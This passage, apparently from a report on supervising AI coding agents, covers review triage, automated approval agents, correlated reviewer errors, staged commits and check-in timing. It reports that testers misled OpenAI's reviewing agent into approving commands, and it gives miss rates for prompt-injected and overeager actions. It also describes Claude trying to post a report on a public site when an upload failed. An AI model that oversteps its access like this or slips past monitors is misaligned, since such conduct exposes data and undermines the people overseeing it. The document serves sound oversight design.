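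The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not make the work feel harder. Adding the "what if" questions to them did not improve the result. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, even though they reduced overreliance less. A company that chooses its review questions based on what reviewers prefer could therefore choose less effective ones.

Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric risk assessments. It also cites five studies in which explanations helped only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. That is a good reason to show reviewers the old invoice, the corrected total and the credit side by side.

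For the billing job, a useful question might be "Which values will the migration discard?" The reviewer has to look at the change set to answer it, but this takes less than a minute. Asking it for every routine change would probably lead to habituation again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos does not establish the same effect in software review. It also warns against adding such a question while keeping an impossible deadline, because reviewers may have even less time for the most serious cases.

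### Meta's triage by risk

Triage gives people fewer changes to read. Meta's system, RADAR, decides which code changes can go live without a human reviewer. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe three layers for changes that AI tools write, all of which a change must pass:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code and tools without a good record. A standing set of instructions for one kind of edit, such as removing unused code, qualifies only if it has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days.
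2. A trained model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. The change must fall within the safest 20% or 50%, depending on its source.
3. A language model reads the code. It must place every edit in a safe category, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

Approved changes then wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them.

In the paper's example, the risk score can flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. At that setting, a flagged change is more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, so a reviewer's time is much better spent on the flagged changes. The other 40% of incident-causing changes would go unflagged.

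RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 live. Engineers reverted its changes a third as often as others, and they caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. These figures show that triage can work at a very large scale, but they say little about how good the automated review is. RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so they should have fewer incidents whoever reviews them. To measure the reviewer, Meta would have to send a random share of the eligible changes to people and compare the results. (The paper's reported 330% reduction in median completion time can't be right as worded, because a time can't fall by more than 100%.)

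RADAR also keeps its hands off code that falls under US financial reporting controls, which could well include a billing system.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox and normally needs the user's approval to do anything outside it, such as contacting a blocked website. With Auto-review, a second agent approves or denies these requests instead. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this agent receives a shortened record of the session and the exact request, but not Codex's hidden reasoning. If it denies a request, it gives a reason, and Codex must find a safer approach or ask the user. Codex's turn ends after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews.

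Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with a snapshot from inside OpenAI:

```
10,000 actions
  9,280  stayed inside the sandbox (no review)
    720  asked to leave it (reviewed)
           713  approved
             7  denied
                  4  continued by a safer route
                  3  stopped and asked the user
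```

With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. With Auto-review, three did.

The reviewer approved 99% of the requests it saw, but an approval rate does not measure accuracy. If 8 of the 720 requests were harmful, a reviewer could approve 713 either by denying seven harmful requests and letting one through, or by denying seven harmless requests and letting all eight harmful ones through. OpenAI also measured a 99.1% approval rate on requests that users had approved, which shows that the reviewing agent rarely blocks what users would allow. The same post says that users sometimes approve commands they don't fully understand.

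To measure accuracy, OpenAI ran the reviewer on cases it knew to be dangerous:

| Type of case | Share denied |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions: unintended data transfers, weakened security, irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Actions prompted by hostile instructions in outside text | 99.3% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench, where one denial anywhere in the run counts | 96.1% |

The middle figure covers running outside code, leaking secrets and uploading data. Including deletions and data tampering lowers it to 90.2%, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious. The first row is the most relevant to the billing job, where the most likely danger is an agent that does too much. About one in ten of the cases in that row got through. Many of the test cases were synthetic, so the table can't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. OpenAI's testers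 also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the company does not present the reviewer as a guarantee.

Auto-review is an automated permission prompt, not a deferred commit. An approved action takes effect immediately, and the reviewer does not judge actions that stay inside the sandbox. The same kind of agent could review a finished change set, where it would see all 40 emails and the new code.

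### Monperrus's case against routine human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents should take over most code review entirely. The argument has three parts:

- **Agents can do everything review is for.** They can find defects, enforce a consistent style, explain changes to colleagues and keep a team informed, at lower cost.
- **Having people review agents' code is a dead end.** The code looks plausible, its errors are subtle, and there is too much of it, so approvals become a formality.
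- **The costs now exceed the benefits.** Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their time on review, and the set of defects that only a person would catch keeps shrinking.

Monperrus would keep human reviewers for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code where someone must bear legal responsibility. An independent agent would approve the rest.

The second part fits much of what happened at the company that doubled its output, where automated review spread as human review declined and the share of changes reverted did not rise. But poor human review is not evidence that agents review well. Monperrus presents no new experiment, and the main evidence of agents' ability is that they can fix more than 80% of the problems in a well-known benchmark. The benchmark supplies tests, so fixing its reported problems is easier to check than finding unreported ones.

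Sending the hardest changes to people who supposedly can't judge agents' code is also somewhat inconsistent. The best reply is that they would have more time for each change. If agents handled nine of the twelve daily changes in the earlier example, the reviewer could spend 30 minutes on each of the other three.

### When two reviewers miss the same thing

A second reviewer helps only with mistakes that the first one misses. Suppose an agent proposes 10 harmful changes. One check misses 40% of harmful changes and another misses 20%. If their errors are independent, 0.8 harmful changes get through on average. If everything the second check misses is also something the first check misses, 2 get through:

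```
independent errors:  10 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.8
nested errors:       10 × 0.2       = 2.0
```

In the nested case, the company might as well switch the first check off, since the second one alone would also let 2 through.

AI reviewers' errors are far from independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two responses and recorded when they were wrong. For ten judges built from five small models, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

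```
n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5
```

Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time when choosing between two responses, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If the errors of the two checks in the example were this strongly correlated, about 1.9 of the 10 harmful changes would get through, nearly as many as in the nested case. Reviewing a change set is a different task, so the exact figure may not carry over.

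Using a different company's model therefore doesn't guarantee independence, and using the same model is probably worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given that answer too. OpenAI's code reviewer shares its underlying model with the agent that writes the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the reviewer found a smaller share of known problems in that agent's code than in human-written code. They also tuned it to raise fewer false alarms, accepting that it would miss some real bugs, so a review without comments is weak evidence that the code is sound.

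Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another company's model raised this to 56.7%, which still left more than 40% of the errors undetected. Two reviews by that other model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study is small, was done by one person, and has incomplete records for the same-model reviews.

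The reviewer's ability clearly matters in Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. They had two models write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review and correct them without running the code:

| Writer | Correct without review | Correct after review by Claude Opus 4.7 | Correct after review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
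| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed its own work, it fixed three solutions and broke three others. GPT-5.5's review made Claude's work worse. A reviewing agent that can only flag problems would avoid replacing good code with bad, though it could still block good code.

Giving the second check different information is a more reliable way to make it independent. Two models that read the same change set can both miss the credit that a colleague issued by phone, while a simple version check on the customer's record would catch it. PostgresAI's arrangement had this advantage because its AI auditor worked alongside measurements from a rehearsal. The mammogram experiment suggests that human reviewers are also more independent before they read the AI's verdict, so it would be sensible to collect their own judgement on the riskiest items first.

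### Requirements nobody wrote down

Suppose the company has promised its auditors that it will keep every original invoice amount for seven years, and the migration discards those amounts. The promise is in a contract that the agents cannot read, so neither the agent that wrote the migration nor the agent that reviews it has a reason to object. A better model would not help, because it could not read the contract either. An accountant might object at once, even when tired.

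Unstated conventions may also explain some of the errors that AI reviewers share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge and found that they were often wrong in the same places. It lists unstated conventions, overly literal reading and similar training as possible causes, but its data could not separate their effects.

Monperrus accepts that people should review changes that depend on requirements no agent has access to. Those changes are hard to identify, because an agent can't flag a change on account of a promise it has no record of. Asking the reviewing agent how confident it is would not solve this. It works better to route changes by their consequences, so that any migration that discards data goes to someone who knows what the data is for, however safe the migration looks. Once the accountant has objected, the company can turn the promise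 into an invariant that software can enforce from then on.

### Who answers for an approval?

If an agent approves the billing job and 40 customers get wrong refunds, someone still has to explain what happened and put it right. Monperrus acknowledges that legal and organisational rules assume a named human decision-maker, but proposes governing agents' approvals like any other automated check. The company would deal with ethical questions when it sets requirements and when it monitors the finished product.

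That is reasonable for a check with a narrow, known purpose, such as a spelling rule. It is harder to accept for an agent that exercises judgement about customers' money. Even for ordinary code, 119 respondents to the survey by Rahman and colleagues said they asked for things like a human explanation, disclosure of AI use or a clear owner before starting a review.

Naming the person who approves a change gives them a reason to decide which items need reading, though the silent approvals in the previous section suggest that a name alone does not make the approval careful. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* quotes a practitioner who believes reviews improve when a team stops accepting "the AI did it" as an excuse.

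The same principle can apply to changes that no person reads. A company that lets an agent approve credits below $100 should record who set that limit, who checks a sample of the credits each week, and who can revoke the permission.

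## What still needs attention while the agent is running?

A reviewer sees the change set only after the agent has stopped. Until then, the agent can still misread its task, spend money or reach a system that nobody staged. People watch agents for four main reasons, and deferred commit helps with some more than others:

| Reason for watching | What staging does | What still needs attention during the run |
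|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Takes over for the effects it holds back | Tasks that must act live |
| Correcting the agent's direction | Postpones the correction until review | Wrong turns that would waste hours of work |
| Limiting cost | Nothing | Spending, and agents that get stuck |
| Noticing leaks | Nothing | Any effect that bypasses staging |

### Harm, leaks and cost

People are poor at stopping harmful actions during a session. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers by replacing the text of one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which software, rather than the user, checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

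Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so developers whose own work is at risk might do better. But the decline over a session fits the habituation research, and it is a good reason to hold effects back instead of relying on someone to catch them.

A person watching the agent's log would also miss many leaks, such as a connection made by a test program. Software is better suited to monitoring network connections and password use, and it can stop the run when it finds something unexpected. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

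Staging doesn't limit how much time or money a run uses, but simple software can. A company can set a spending cap, a time limit and a rule that pauses the agent after it repeats the same failing command. The cap should pause the run and keep the staged work, so that someone can decide whether finishing is worth more money. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers who had stepped in because an agent took too long or spent too much wanted it to check in when time or spending exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the others.

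### What Claude Code users do while it works

Correcting direction is harder to automate, and it accounts for much of the live watching that people do now. Anthropic's study of Claude Code, published in February 2026, measured how this changes with experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude Code runs with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
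| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

The two trends are compatible, because someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic also analysed 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, users supplied context or a correction, and in another 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons, so most of this watching served purposes that staging does not serve.

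Experience may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings at the time pushed newcomers towards approving each action. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode by default, so the newcomers in the study used a noticeably different product from the current one.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns but objected to its work in 45.7%, usually with a correction or a report that something had failed. People therefore already make most corrections after the agent stops. Waiting until then does little harm when a turn lasts 45 seconds, but in a long run the agent can build a lot of work on one mistake.

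Agents can reduce the need for watching by asking when they are unsure. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely asked, using data that covers several agents. A question helps only if someone is available to answer it. Otherwise the agent has to wait or guess.

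### What a late correction costs

Suppose the company asks an agent to rewrite its whole invoicing system, which takes eight hours. The agent makes a mistake, and everything it does afterwards has to be redone. If the mistake is equally likely at any time, reviewing only at the end means redoing four hours of work on average. Checking every two hours reduces this to one hour, because the agent builds on the mistake only until the next check.

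The added checks also interrupt the reviewer, who is presumably doing something else. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research that developers take 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption when fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes when working on architecture or security. The total cost in hours is:

```
expected cost = p × 4/n + (n − 1) × c
```

Here p is the chance of a wrong turn, n is the number of equal stretches between checks, and c is the cost of each added interruption in hours. If a wrong turn is certain (p = 1), the totals are:

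| When the reviewer checks | Added interruptions | Work wasted | Total at 15 minutes per interruption | Total at one hour per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 0 | 4 h | 4 h | 4 h |
| Every four hours | 1 | 2 h | 2.25 h | 3 h |
| Every two hours | 3 | 1 h | 1.75 h | 4 h |
| Every hour | 7 | 0.5 h | 2.25 h | 7.5 h |

Checking every two hours is best if interruptions are short. If each one takes an hour, the three added checks use up all the time they save. If only one job in four goes wrong, a single check halfway is best even with 15-minute interruptions. The formula also treats an hour of the agent's time as equal to an hour of the reviewer's. A company that values its reviewers' time more should check less often, unless someone is waiting for the result.

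In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested intermediate checks with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Their software placed the checks by weighing the time each one takes against the time likely needed to find a mistake and redo the work later. Intermediate checks reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. People spent less time looking for mistakes because they only had to search the steps since the last check.

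The benefit of intermediate checks depended heavily on when the mistake happened. They reduced the time by about 29% for early mistakes and 2% for those in the middle, but added 4.5% for late ones. The tasks took only about four minutes, and participants had no other work to return to, so the experiment did not measure how much the checks would disrupt someone's other work. It still supports checking early, when a misunderstanding can affect the most remaining work.

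Reviewing the agent's plan before it starts work takes the least effort of any check. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Perhaps people find it easier to judge whether a plan matches what they want than whether a command is safe.

### Hedwig: learning when to check in

Check-ins at fixed intervals don't depend on what the agent is doing. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. In the invoicing job, a milestone might be the finished design for the new tables, which a reviewer can judge more easily than whatever the agent is doing at the two-hour mark.

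The survey led to Hedwig, a coding agent that learns when its user wants to be consulted. It works in three steps:

1. It applies the user's fixed rules, such as never writing to the production settings folder. Ordinary software enforces these, so the model can't talk its way around them.
2. It scores each remaining action from 13 features, including the size of the change, its security sensitivity and how often the user has approved or denied similar actions.
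3. In the paper's example, actions that score above 0.90 go ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 go ahead but appear in a summary, and those below 0.20 trigger a live check-in.

Each user decision then adjusts the scoring. Five approvals for a minor file make check-ins about it less likely, while three denials for a file that other programs depend on make them more likely.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small tasks with 11 changes in total, using invented approval histories. For a cautious user, an AI judge decided that four changes needed a check-in. Hedwig caught all four and asked about two others. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, caught two. For a permissive user, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. The test had one run per condition and no real users, so it is only a demonstration.

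Learning from approvals is also risky, because Hedwig may learn to ask less often from a user who approves changes without reading them. It records how carefully the user reviews, which may help, but it does not yet account for whether a change can be undone. That gap matters less with staging, because check-ins can focus on direction and leave most of the dangerous actions for the commit.

Software can also correct an agent without involving the user. *Wink* (2026) describes a second agent that runs alongside a coding agent, detects when it has departed from its instructions and redirects it. Wink's developers tested it in a production setting that serves thousands of programmers. But the second agent can only check the work against instructions someone has given. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people who asked an agent to buy toothpaste often did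 not mention a brand until they saw the agent choosing the wrong one.

### When the user changes the request midway

Treating a run as a closed transaction doesn't allow for this sort of discovery. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, object that it forces the user either to wait for a result that may be wrong or to interrupt the run and lose all progress. They propose letting the user revise the request during the run, while the agent keeps whatever work still fits.

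Complete changes of mind seem fairly uncommon. They accounted for 5% of the interruptions in Anthropic's study, and Baumann and colleagues classified 5% to 8% of sessions as ones where the user changed the goal midway. Users more often refine the task gradually. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start.

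Zhai and colleagues argue that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". Even a model that plans better can't unsend an email. They divide actions into four classes: idempotent, which change nothing outside the agent; reversible, which have an exact undo; compensable, which the agent can make up for but not exactly undo; and irreversible. If a new request conflicts with an earlier compensable action, the agent has to compensate for it. If the request conflicts with an irreversible action, the agent can't fully satisfy it.

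This is a strong argument for staging, because holding an action back changes its class:

| Action | If it takes effect immediately | While it is staged |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an invoice | Idempotent | Idempotent |
| Editing the code | Reversible | Reversible |
| Emailing a customer | Compensable, with a correction | Reversible: delete it from the outbox |
| Making a bank payment | Irreversible once settled | Reversible: delete it from the queue |

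If a manager decides midway that customers owed less than $5 should not get an email, the billing agent can delete those emails from the outbox. Zhai and colleagues recommend deferring irreversible steps. They object to closing the conversation during a run, which deferred commit does not require.

Their method for handling a revision, the Revision Absorber, looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It returns to the point just before that action, undoes or compensates for what came after, and makes a new plan from there. They compared it with undoing everything and starting again, using simulated tools and revisions that deliberately contradicted something the agent had already done:

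| Average per run | Revision Absorber | Full restart |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, scored from 1 to 5 by an AI judge | 3.07 | 3.17 |
| Completed steps thrown away | 0.78 | 11.41 |
| Actions undone or compensated for | 0.78 | 3.44 |
| Total steps | 27.6 | 30.2 |
| Tokens | 136,800 | 116,600 |

The difference in quality was small enough to be due to chance. The Absorber discarded far less work, but it took only 9% fewer steps overall and used 17% more tokens. Its main practical advantage is that it undoes fewer actions, which matters on live systems, where each compensation might mean another apology to a customer. With staging, most compensations would be deletions from a queue, so a restart would do less harm.

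Agents that knew the revised request from the start scored 3.79, so neither method fully made up for learning of it late. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, found similar difficulties on 165 web tasks. When a user added a requirement partway through, the best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 55% of the tasks. Newer models probably do better, but a change set should still list every instruction the user gave during the run, so the reviewer can check the result against the final request.

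### Watching the commit

The commit brings back the problem that staging was meant to avoid. An outbox can send 40 emails in seconds, too fast for anyone to notice a mistake and stop it. The whole commit therefore needs the kind of plan that a gradual release has. For the billing job, it might look like this:

| Step | Halt if | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Table migration | A lock lasts more than two seconds, or any row disappears | Restore the old columns, which the migration keeps for a week |
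| Invoice code | A new invoice's total differs from an independent calculation | Revert the merge and check every invoice issued since |
| 40 credits | The total exceeds the approved amount | Charge back the incorrect credits |
| 40 emails, starting with five | Any of the first five bounces | Keep the other 35 in the outbox and correct any that were wrong |

The halt conditions have to stop the commit when they detect a problem. At Cloudflare, an automated test detected a problem but did not stop the change. The company should also rehearse the rollback on the database branch, including with invoices created after the migration.

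A halt does not have to undo everything. If the credits fail but the migration and the code are working, the company can apply the Absorber's rule and keep both. This becomes harder once the emails go out, so the system should pause before sending any, while someone with the authority to cancel them checks the credits in the live accounts.
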